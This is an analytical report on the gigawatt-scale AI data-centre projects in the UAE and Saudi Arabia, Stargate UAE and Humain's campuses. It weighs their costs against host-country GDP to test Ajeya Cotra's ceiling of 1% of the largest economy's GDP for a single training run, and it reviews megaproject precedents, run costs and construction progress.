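# Gigawatt AI campuses in the Gulf states relative to host-country GDP

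## The question and the spending ceiling it tests

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced data-centre projects for artificial intelligence (AI) with capacities of one to six gigawatts. These data centres house very large numbers of specialised chips, along with the power equipment, cooling and network links they need. The full cost of the larger projects would be a large fraction of the host country's annual output, but a modest fraction of that of the United States. For example, if a country's economy is one-fiftieth the size of the American one, a project worth a quarter of its annual output is worth half of one per cent of American output.

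Forecasters of AI progress have tied their estimates of future spending to American GDP. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes that the computation for training a single AI model would never cost more than about 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest national economy. If governments with oil and gas wealth could concentrate more money than that at one site, forecasts built on this spending ceiling would predict some very large AI models too late. If they cannot, the Gulf projects may still change where the computing happens, but they would not affect the ceiling.

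### Terms

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Builders describe a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. For comparison, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts New York City's average consumption at 5.7 GW and the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant at 7.1 GW. A campus is a group of data-centre buildings on one site that share a power supply and network links. A tenant is a company that rents capacity there and decides what runs on it.

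Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, measured here at current prices. Host GDP is the GDP of the country where a campus is located. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and Gulf governments have built theirs mostly from oil and gas income.

GDP is a flow, an amount per year, while a sovereign wealth fund's assets are a stock, an amount held at a given date. The total cost of a campus is a single sum, so dividing it by host GDP compares a total with an annual amount. The ratio is a fair measure of how large the project is for the country. But a campus costing 40% of GDP does not necessarily take 40% of one year's production away from other uses, because the spending is spread over several years of construction, foreign companies may pay part of the bill, and a fund can sell assets to pay its own part.

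A training run is one continuous computation that produces an AI model. For weeks or months, chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Cost figures for a run are usually amortised, meaning they include only the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* amortises hardware this way, adds electricity, and excludes experiments before the final run. A campus costs far more than any one run on it because the machines keep working after the run ends.

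### How Cotra arrived at 1%

Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", which Karnofsky describes in *Forecasting transformative AI* as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". She first estimated how much computation this would have taken with 2020 methods, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain (hence "biological anchors"). She then projected the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods, and how much somebody would be willing to pay. The 1% ceiling is part of the projection of willingness to pay.

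*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a later comparison of forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, quotes the relevant passages from Cotra with page numbers. Cotra's spending path begins with a $1 billion run in 2025. To reach that from its 2020 level, spending on the most expensive run had to double about every six months. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google.

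For the years up to 2040, Cotra worked from company balance sheets. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that a company could borrow between 10% and 50% of its market value for a project as promising as transformative AI, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow faster than the economy if AI kept improving. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars therefore seemed possible by about 2040.

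Only part of that money would pay for the final run, because the project would also have to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run itself in 2040. A hundredfold rise over fifteen years means spending doubles every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. Hadshar, with Cotra's agreement, used a doubling time of 2.5 years for the whole period from 2025.

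Growth at that rate cannot last, since spending would eventually outgrow the economy that funds it. Cotra assumed that spending growth would slow until spending reached a ceiling, after which spending would rise only as fast as the GDP of the largest national economy. She took that rate to be 3% a year, close to the American average of recent decades. She set the ceiling by "anchoring to the costs of major technological megaprojects". The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. From these two cases, she assumed that the computation for one training run would cost at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

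Dividing Cotra's shares by the number of years gives 0.34% of GDP a year for the Manhattan Project and 0.9% a year for Apollo. The 1% ceiling is a round number slightly above the higher figure. It is a judgement about what a rich country will tolerate, based on two cases from one country, and Cotra presented the whole report as work in progress. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she had spent most of her time on the computation requirements and relatively little on the forecasts of prices, efficiency and spending.

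On Cotra's path, spending would stay below the ceiling for a long time. One per cent of American GDP was about $305 billion in 2025, using Berg and Ho's conversion, and would be about $475 billion in 2040 at 3% growth. A $100 billion training run in 2040 would be a little over a fifth of the ceiling, ignoring inflation since 2020 (Cotra's estimates are in 2020 dollars). If spending kept doubling every two years, it would reach the ceiling around 2045, or later if spending growth slowed first, as she expected.

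The ceiling is more demanding than it looks because it counts only the final run. If that run costs 1% of a year's GDP, her multiple puts the whole project at between 2% and 10%. The low end falls between her figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and the high end is nearly three times her figure for Apollo. Unless it kept its experiments unusually cheap, a country or company that spent 1% of American GDP on one run would have run a larger programme than either of the precedents the number comes from.

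### The Manhattan and Apollo shares

Published estimates of the share of GDP spent on these two programmes differ considerably, in Apollo's case by a factor of nine. The US Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), gave 0.4% for each in its peak year. In July 2025, Berg and Ho, who work with the research institute Epoch AI, gave 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 0.8% for the space effort.

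| Programme | Cotra's cumulative share of one year's GDP, as quoted by Hadshar | The same, per year | Peak year, Congressional Research Service | Peak year, Berg and Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7% over five years | 0.34% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 3.6% over four peak years | 0.9% | 0.4% (Apollo alone) | 0.8% (all of NASA) |

The Manhattan Project figures are consistent. Cotra divided five years of spending by a single year's GDP, while the others used only the peak year. A programme that averages 0.34% of GDP a year can easily peak at 0.4%.

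The Apollo figures are harder to reconcile, partly because the sources count different spending. NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal year 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo, according to the Congressional Research Service. Berg and Ho's 0.8% covers the whole agency. But if $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, then $4.5 billion was about 0.6%, so the difference in coverage explains only some of the gap. Cotra's four-year average of 0.9% exceeds both published peaks, which would be impossible if all three figures measured the same spending against the same GDP. She must have counted something wider or used a smaller GDP.

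By Cotra's figures, 1% of GDP is slightly more than the United States spent on Apollo. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, it is two and a half times what the country spent on either programme in its most expensive year. Read strictly, the precedents support a lower ceiling, and spending 1% on a single run would go well beyond them.

The two programmes also shared unusual conditions. The Congressional Research Service points to a perceived military or strategic threat, a single clear goal, and a government that was itself the customer. Federal energy research after the 1973 oil shock, which peaked at 0.1% of GDP, had several goals, some of them conflicting, and ultimately depended on private buyers. The Manhattan Project was also secret. In 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department almost unlimited funding without knowing what the money would buy, and the project's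 cost rose from an original estimate of about $148 million to $2.2 billion. A share of GDP taken from such cases shows what a government spent under pressure, and is a weaker guide to what a company or an investment fund would spend when it expects a return.

### National output or world output

A reader of the draft report objected to using national GDP as the yardstick, because the spending might come from multinational corporations, which depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. Using world output instead would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings at most. At one doubling every two years, spending could grow for another four to six years before flattening out. The reader also doubted that past governments and very large future companies could be compared directly. A company doesn't have to fund an army or welfare state, but it also controls far less than a whole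 economy.

Cotra replied that she had considered using world output, but found that she then wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination would probably remain weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation, "even if it's not actually a literal nation". She chose GDP because it had more reference points.

Her answer allows for an alliance. She meant a limit on how large a pool of money people can direct to one purpose, and she used the American economy as a familiar example. American companies, Gulf funds and international lenders could also form such a pool, but they would have to hold together about as well as a country does, which is a demanding condition when they answer to different governments.

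Cotra also sketched a better method, which is to estimate the economic gain from a transformative model, the share its developer would capture, and the size of the leading companies over time, then calculate how much a rational firm should invest. The reader expected some of the money to come from people who did not demand a return on schedule, much as one of Microsoft's owners had devoted his fortune to global development. Cotra agreed that spending might differ from the rational amount, but thought it more likely to fall short, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might be unable to raise enough capital.

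A sovereign wealth fund could loosen that constraint. It already holds its assets, so it does not have to persuade lenders, and its owner can accept a long wait or a low return for political reasons. This could raise the ceiling only if a lack of capital is what limits spending. More capital helps a company that wants to spend $50 billion on a training run but can raise only $20 billion, not one that has the money and sees no use for so large a run.

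### What developers have spent so far

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million, about half of Cotra's $1 billion figure for 2025. Epoch AI reached this sum in two ways. The first multiplies an estimated 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip use by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second adds the chips' loss of value during the run to the cost of electricity. Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is little evidence that the estimate is right.

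OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seems to have cost about as much. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of $400 million or $500 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

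No training run with a public cost estimate had reached $1 billion by mid-2026, though an unpublished one may have. Cotra's forecast included unpublished runs, and in 2020 she guessed that the largest of these was already 2 to 8 times the size of the largest well-known run. By 2022, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was "a little less likely" because technology shares had fallen.

An error of a factor of two is not bad for a quantity that had been doubling every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, rates Cotra as "pretty close" on the growth of willingness to spend. It finds that her main error was expecting the efficiency of training methods to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. As a given result takes less computation each year, a developer can achieve more before its spending approaches the ceiling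 of 1% of a country's GDP, and may never need to spend that much.

Her multiple of 2 to 10 looks low, if anything. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, excluding salaries, which is roughly ten times the probable cost of GPT-4.5's final run. The comparison is loose, because the $5 billion served several models and comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI puts the projected figure for 2025 at about $9 billion. Large budgets for computation can thus grow quickly while the largest single run grows slowly or not at all.

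Spending remains far below the ceiling by any of these measures. The $490 million for Grok 4 is about one six-hundredth of 1% of American GDP, so the cost of a run would have to double a little more than nine times to reach the ceiling. According to Poleg, the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about one doubling a year. If that pace held, a run would reach the ceiling in the mid-2030s. At Cotra's pace of one doubling every two years, it would do so in the mid-2040s.

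### A national or international megaproject

Other forecasters expected far less spending than Cotra did. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters (with strong records in earlier forecasting contests), made and discussed predictions. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster answered $35 million for 2024, and that the answers for later years implied spending would double every 8.4 years. At that rate it would reach about $300 million in 2050. If Epoch AI's estimate is anywhere near right, spending on Grok 4 passed that sum in 2025.

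Many of the forecasters multiplied the cost of recent training runs by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of data. Those who forecast higher costs reasoned as Cotra had, from company budgets and the cost of past megaprojects.

One argument in the second group anticipates the Gulf case. A state or group of states might launch a large public project for AI, like the Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider or the ITER fusion reactor. One team wrote that "the probability of such a collaboration eventually appearing is not small" and named rivalry between China and the United States as another route to the same result. A forecast based on company budgets leaves out this kind of payer. The argument doesn't include an amount, and the examples do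 not settle one, because the Manhattan Project belonged to a single country at war, while the collider and the reactor are collaborations among many.

Forecasters in the tournament broadly agreed that running an experiment for more than a few months was unwise. One suggested that this might limit spending on a single run, because the number of chips that can work in parallel and the size of the data centre that holds them are also limited. If so, a campus of several gigawatts raises a physical limit on the cost of a run, whoever pays for it. The forecasters thought it equally possible that developers would turn to modular systems, in which total spending on AI rises a great deal while each run stays small. A large campus would then run many medium-sized jobs.

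Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a US national AI project could support. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' computing resources and invest the same share of GDP as the country spent on NASA at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be about $122 billion a year. They also assumed that the investment would last three years, that 80% of it would go to hardware, and that chips would give 30% more computation per dollar each year. A 100-day run on all the machines would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations researchers count to measure training.

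As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that a single project used all the chips, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate, between this figure and the earlier one, is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. The machines would draw 7.4 GW, more than the largest of the announced Gulf projects. Berg and Ho thought that the United States could supply the power, since companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the plants would cost only about $8 billion.

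Berg and Ho were not predicting such a project, and they named reasons it might fail, including a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips and the time needed for test runs before a very large one. Their estimate is still the most concrete picture of a programme near Cotra's percentage, and it shows how high her ceiling is. Even with investment of 0.8% of GDP a year for three years, the run would cost well below 1% of GDP, because the hardware would outlast the hundred-day run and only part of the hardware's cost would count towards it.

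### Who pays, and where the machines stand

Cotra's ceiling sets an amount of spending but doesn't specify who pays or where the money is spent. She bases her forecast for 2040 on the cash and credit of American technology companies, and the ceiling on two American government programmes. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* takes the spending forecast to be about "large actors (like governments)". The calculation uses the largest economy only to set the size of the ceiling. A training run in Abu Dhabi, on chips that an Emirati fund had bought for an American tenant, would count against 1% of US GDP just as a run in Texas would.

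The definition therefore allows Gulf money to breach the ceiling, but the reasoning behind it suggests a much lower limit for a Gulf state. If 1% of GDP is about the most that a country will devote to such a purpose, then a country with one-fiftieth of American output will stop at about $6 billion, or 0.02% of US GDP. To reach the American ceiling by itself, it would have to spend half a year's output on the computation for one model, a far larger share than the Manhattan Project or Apollo took. Yearly income could not cover that, so the money would have to come from accumulated savings or from foreign companies and lenders who pay for machines in the Gulf.

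## The UAE-US AI Campus and Stargate UAE

The main project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for 5 GW of data centres near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building for OpenAI. Builders have concentrated on the first 200 MW, which was close to completion in October 2026. News reports often confuse the campus, the cluster and the first 200 MW, which can make their costs and dates badly misleading, since the full campus would have 25 times the capacity of the part nearing completion.

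### The campus and its phases

UAE President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan and US President Donald Trump attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. Large American cloud companies would use it to serve customers within 3,200 km, where nearly half of the world's population lives.

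A week later, six companies announced Stargate UAE. Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre programme, which began in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank as partners. The launch announcement on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), describes a 1 GW cluster inside a 5 GW campus, with the first 200 MW to start in 2026. Later reports distinguished these sizes less carefully, perhaps because the proportions are the same. Stargate UAE is 20% of the campus, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* points out, and the first 200 MW are 20% of Stargate UAE. Journalists and officials have used "first phase" for both the 1 GW cluster and its first 200 MW.

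The launch text promises "low latency inferencing", which means running finished models with little delay for nearby users. Neither it nor OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* mentions training new models. OpenAI could still train models in Abu Dhabi, since the same chips can do both. But the companies have not described the site as a place for very large training runs, so a gigawatt of capacity there may not all be used for a single run.

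### Builders, operators and suppliers

G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. Its backers include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centres, which has 73% of the UAE's data-centre market according to MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects*, is responsible for construction.

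Khazna has long experience, mostly with smaller buildings. In August 2026 its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, told Khaleej Times that the company had 30 live data centres and about 300 MW in operation in the UAE (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Stargate UAE's first two buildings are 100 MW each, and Jasmin said that running a 100 MW site was "very different than running a 20-megawatt or a 30-megawatt site". Khazna expects individual AI clusters to reach up to 250 MW, so a job that used a full gigawatt might have to run across several.

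OpenAI and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, are to operate Stargate UAE. The launch text doesn't explain how they will divide the work. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, its most advanced at the time. Cisco, which makes network equipment, provides connections and security. It joined as a "preferred technology partner" through a memorandum of understanding, a looser commitment than a contract to build or buy something (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, 2025).

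The launch text names SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, but does not describe its role. SoftBank may be providing capital, although none of the partners said so. Semafor also lists MGX as a partner. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, owns part of the American Stargate venture, but the launch text for the Abu Dhabi project does not mention it. South Korea joined in November 2025 and agreed to supply computing power and energy infrastructure, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*.

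### What the project is supposed to cost

Neither OpenAI nor the UAE government gave a cost in their launch announcements. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) quoted an unnamed source who said that new Emirati investments through G42 could total $20 billion. The source expected G42 to spend $8 billion to $10 billion in the Gulf and a similar amount in the United States, where the UAE had promised to match its investment at home.

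At a conference in Abu Dhabi on 26 January 2026, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, described a campus "larger than Monaco that is going to cost more than $30 billion to build". Cabral, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applied this figure to "the 5-gigawatt Stargate UAE", which conflates the full campus with its first phase. Cabral also described the figure as 50% above an initial forecast "in the $20 billion range" from the spring of 2025.

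That increase may never have happened. If the earlier forecast was the one Axios reported, about half of it was for projects in the United States, and at most $10 billion was for the Gulf. Axios' source also described what G42 would spend, while the minister described what the site would cost, so the two figures may cover different things and the difference between them doesn't measure a cost overrun.

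In September 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* called Stargate UAE "a $30-billion, 1-gigawatt compute cluster". That is nearly the same sum the minister gave, but for a project a fifth of the size, and Reuters did not give a source for it. It may be the minister's number applied only to the part of the campus properly called Stargate UAE, in which case the two statements do not confirm each other.

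The minister's $30 billion looks too low to cover all 5 GW. In May 2025, PYMNTS's *Oracle to Buy $40 Billion Worth of Nvidia Chips*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. That is about $33 billion per gigawatt for chips alone. Spread over 5 GW, $30 billion is $6 billion per gigawatt, less than a fifth of that amount, so it could cover the whole campus only if the minister left out the chips. Even without chips it looks low, because if the $8 billion to $10 billion that Axios reported was for one gigawatt's buildings, buildings for the whole campus would cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

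$30 billion is a plausible price for 1 GW, including the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), a page last updated on 18 November, estimates a capital cost of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt and $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. Epoch AI's figures for large American sites also work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, so it probably applied a standard rate to Abu Dhabi, and its estimates contain little local information.

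The $30 billion and $37.9 billion figures could differ partly because they define "a gigawatt" differently. Epoch AI counts IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware needs, and leaves out cooling. The press described the Abilene site as 1.2 GW, but Epoch AI counts 824 MW of IT power there. If G42's gigawatt includes cooling in the same proportion, the computing hardware in Abu Dhabi would need about 690 MW, and the site would cost about $26 billion at Epoch AI's rate. The Reuters figure of $30 billion falls between $26 billion and $37.9 billion.

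The 1 GW reading is therefore much more plausible, although nobody has published a breakdown that would prove it. The $30 billion probably excludes the power stations that state utilities are building elsewhere, and it may exclude the protection against missiles and drones that officials began planning after Iran attacked the UAE in 2026. Reuters could not establish how much that protection would add to the cost.

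### Who pays for the buildings and the chips

G42 said at the launch that it would pay for the buildings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Some of the money may be borrowed. w.media's *Khazna Data Centers secures over US$ 2 billion for global expansion* (2025) reported that Khazna announced a $2.62 billion loan in September 2025 from two Emirati banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank, for up to ten years. MEED lists two new data centres in Abu Dhabi, one in Dubai and one in Ajman as the projects the loan supports, but does not name Stargate UAE. The two Abu Dhabi sites could be Stargate UAE's first two buildings, but even then the loan, shared among four data centres, would cover only a small part of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first 200 MW.

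Khazna has some security for its own spending because, according to Jasmin, customers had already leased the capacity it was building in the UAE. He said the company expected to have almost 700 MW live there within 12 to 14 months. A signed lease makes it easier to borrow against a building because the lender can see where the repayments will come from, but the project's finances then depend partly on the tenant's ability to pay rent.

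The chips cost far more than the buildings, and it is less clear who will own them. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner and OpenAI the user. The best evidence is an American export authorisation from November 2025, which allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, described the authorisation as part of the Stargate UAE project. He said the UAE previously had only a "couple of thousand" such chips (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

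Oracle could also own some of the chips. At Abilene it was to buy the chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI, and Epoch AI cites reported agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the UAE. Who owns the chips affects any estimate of how much Gulf money goes into AI. If G42 pays only for buildings, its share of the cost of the first gigawatt could be around $10 billion. If it also buys the chips, it would have to raise most of the $30 billion or more, and would recover the money over several years in rent from OpenAI or Oracle. Under both arrangements the American companies would operate the machines.

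The authorisation for 35,000 chips would not fill the first two buildings. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to have the computing power of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. It counts a B300, the processor in the GB300 systems, as about 2.5 H100s, which implies roughly 100,000 B300s. Reuters gave the same number at the launch in *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), carried by Gulf Today. If the authorisation counts chips in the same way, it covers a little over a third of that number. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated for G42 with the Commerce Department, told Semafor that the campus was "going to require a lot more".

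### Construction up to November 2026

Epoch AI's satellite record shows workers clearing land for two buildings on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after the launch. In October 2025 Khazna said it had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and the first mechanical systems had reached the site. It planned to build in five stages and hoped to finish the whole gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. Hassan Al Naqbi, Khazna's chief executive, said the company would build "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months. Taken literally, this meant between April and October 2027, but a G42 representative said at the same time that delivery was on course for 2026.

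Al Mubarak was more definite in December 2025, promising that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By that December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. A satellite image from 16 November 2025 supports part of this account. It shows two partly finished buildings, but Epoch AI found no clear sign that work had started on others.

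On 9 May 2026, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the United States, said that a first batch of advanced AI chips had reached the UAE and that the first 200 MW would start "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). He did not give the number of chips or say that they were already at the site.

A June 2026 report cites unnamed officials as saying that the first phase will be much larger, at 500 MW, and will start before the end of the year (Zawya, 2026). This figure is almost certainly a mistake. The ambassador had said 200 MW a month earlier, and both Khazna and Reuters used that figure afterwards. Another 300 MW would have needed three more buildings of the same size, and Epoch AI allows about a year and a half for each. The November 2025 image showed no sign of them. Zawya's report also places Trump's visit to the UAE "earlier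 this year", although it was in May 2025, so its other details need checking too.

In August, Jasmin said Khazna had enclosed the two 100 MW buildings within about 12 months of the project's announcement. Workers had placed equipment on the roofs and were installing more inside. He said the war had not delayed deliveries, because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in weatherproof storage on site. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. Jasmin's job is to sell this capacity, but his account is specific and fits the earlier satellite image.

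The first 200 MW had not opened by the end of the third quarter. On 8 October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described it as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company who said that work had "never stopped". Later that month, Andrea Zanon, an adviser on economic strategy, wrote in an opinion article in The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), that the first phase was going ahead but that it was unclear how far it had progressed.

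On 18 November, Epoch AI listed the site's operating power as zero and expected the first 200 MW to start in December. The evidence for this forecast is thin because Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch compared the two buildings with a similar Khazna data centre in Ajman, which was more than a year late and also due in December 2026. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster. A December start would miss Al Mubarak's target by a few months but meet the original promise of a 2026 start.

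The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE are much less certain. Epoch AI's central estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which assumes Khazna would start eight more 100 MW buildings over several months from about December 2025. There is no public evidence that it did. If Khazna starts them at the end of 2026 and takes as long as for the first two, it will finish in mid-2028 at the earliest. That would still be within the three years Khazna gave itself in October 2025.

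### Stargate UAE beside the largest operating sites

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the world's largest operating AI data centre, with about 946 MW of IT power. A site at New Carlisle in the United States, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, has since overtaken it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an increase there from 910 MW to 1,037 MW on 19 October. The table uses this record, the page on Stargate UAE and the November edition of Epoch AI's ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

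| Site | IT power in November 2026 | Projected IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 824 MW | Reached in November 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | 0 MW | 1,000 MW | Early 2028 |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first three could be wrong. The gap in capacity between those three and the Abu Dhabi campus is too large for such errors to change which is bigger. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will equal about a fifth of New Carlisle's present capacity.

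A finished Stargate UAE would be about as large as the biggest site operating today, but at least five American sites would be larger in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks by planned size, should reach 2,263 MW that year. The UAE would move ahead only with the full 5 GW campus, which would be more than twice Fairwater's size. Epoch AI does not include the full campus in its ranking, which covers planned sites only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.

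Capacity beyond the first gigawatt exists only as a plan. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A year later, Zanon wrote that everything beyond the first phase "remains on paper". The plan may change, since four of Reuters' sources said the later phases would probably be spread across several sites in the country. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

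## Humain's data centres in Saudi Arabia

Humain is Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025. The fund formed Humain by merging existing state-controlled AI businesses, including the technology arm of the national oil company, Saudi Aramco, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, and Tareq Amin, who used to run the Aramco unit, is its chief executive.

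Humain's targets combine data centres in and around Riyadh and on the Red Sea coast, some of which its partners will own, so they are not comparable with the 5 GW planned for a single site in Abu Dhabi. EnterpriseAM's *Humain's buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) counts 211 plots of land across the country. One of Humain's planned campuses would reach 6 GW, more than the Abu Dhabi project, but by October 2026 the company was only seeking a builder for the campus's first 100 MW.

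### Targets and capacity in operation

Amin originally planned to have 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund* (May 2025). Humain has since raised the 2030 target to 3 GW and now describes the 2034 target as more than 6 GW. In October 2026 Amin added a goal of 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Some reports still use the old numbers, including Hancock's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026), which gave 1.9 GW for 2030 in the same week that Amin told another journalist he was building towards 3 GW.

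Humain's current operating capacity is unclear. The company had not disclosed it by August 2025, and later announcements mostly name computing systems without giving their power. By early September 2026 it was running a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and a separate system on AMD's MI355X chips, both with paying customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

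Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia's data centres had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain's share must be well below that total, because Center3, a subsidiary of the kingdom's largest telecoms company, built nearly half of the country's data centres. To reach 1.7 GW in 2027, Humain alone would need more than three and a half times the country's early-2026 capacity.

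### The Al-Saad campus near Riyadh

The largest site in Humain's plans is at Al-Saad, east of Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) describes a site of 24 square kilometres with six plots of 1 GW each. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026), an entry in a construction project database, places the site about 130 km from the city. Two of the plots belong to the first phase and four to the second.

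In May 2026 Humain invited bids for the shared infrastructure, including roads, water, fibre-optic cables and a high-voltage network. The tender includes a 2,000 megavolt-ampere bulk supply point, the connection through which the campus would draw power from the national grid. That is at most about 2,000 MW, so it would serve the two plots of the first phase, less whatever power the cooling uses. The other 4 GW would need further connections, which suggests that Humain is planning only for the first phase so far.

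Humain had chosen an infrastructure contractor for its planned 6 GW campus by 24 September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later, it sought bids for a 100 MW data centre on the site, equal to a sixtieth of the campus's planned capacity, with an option to expand to 200 MW, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

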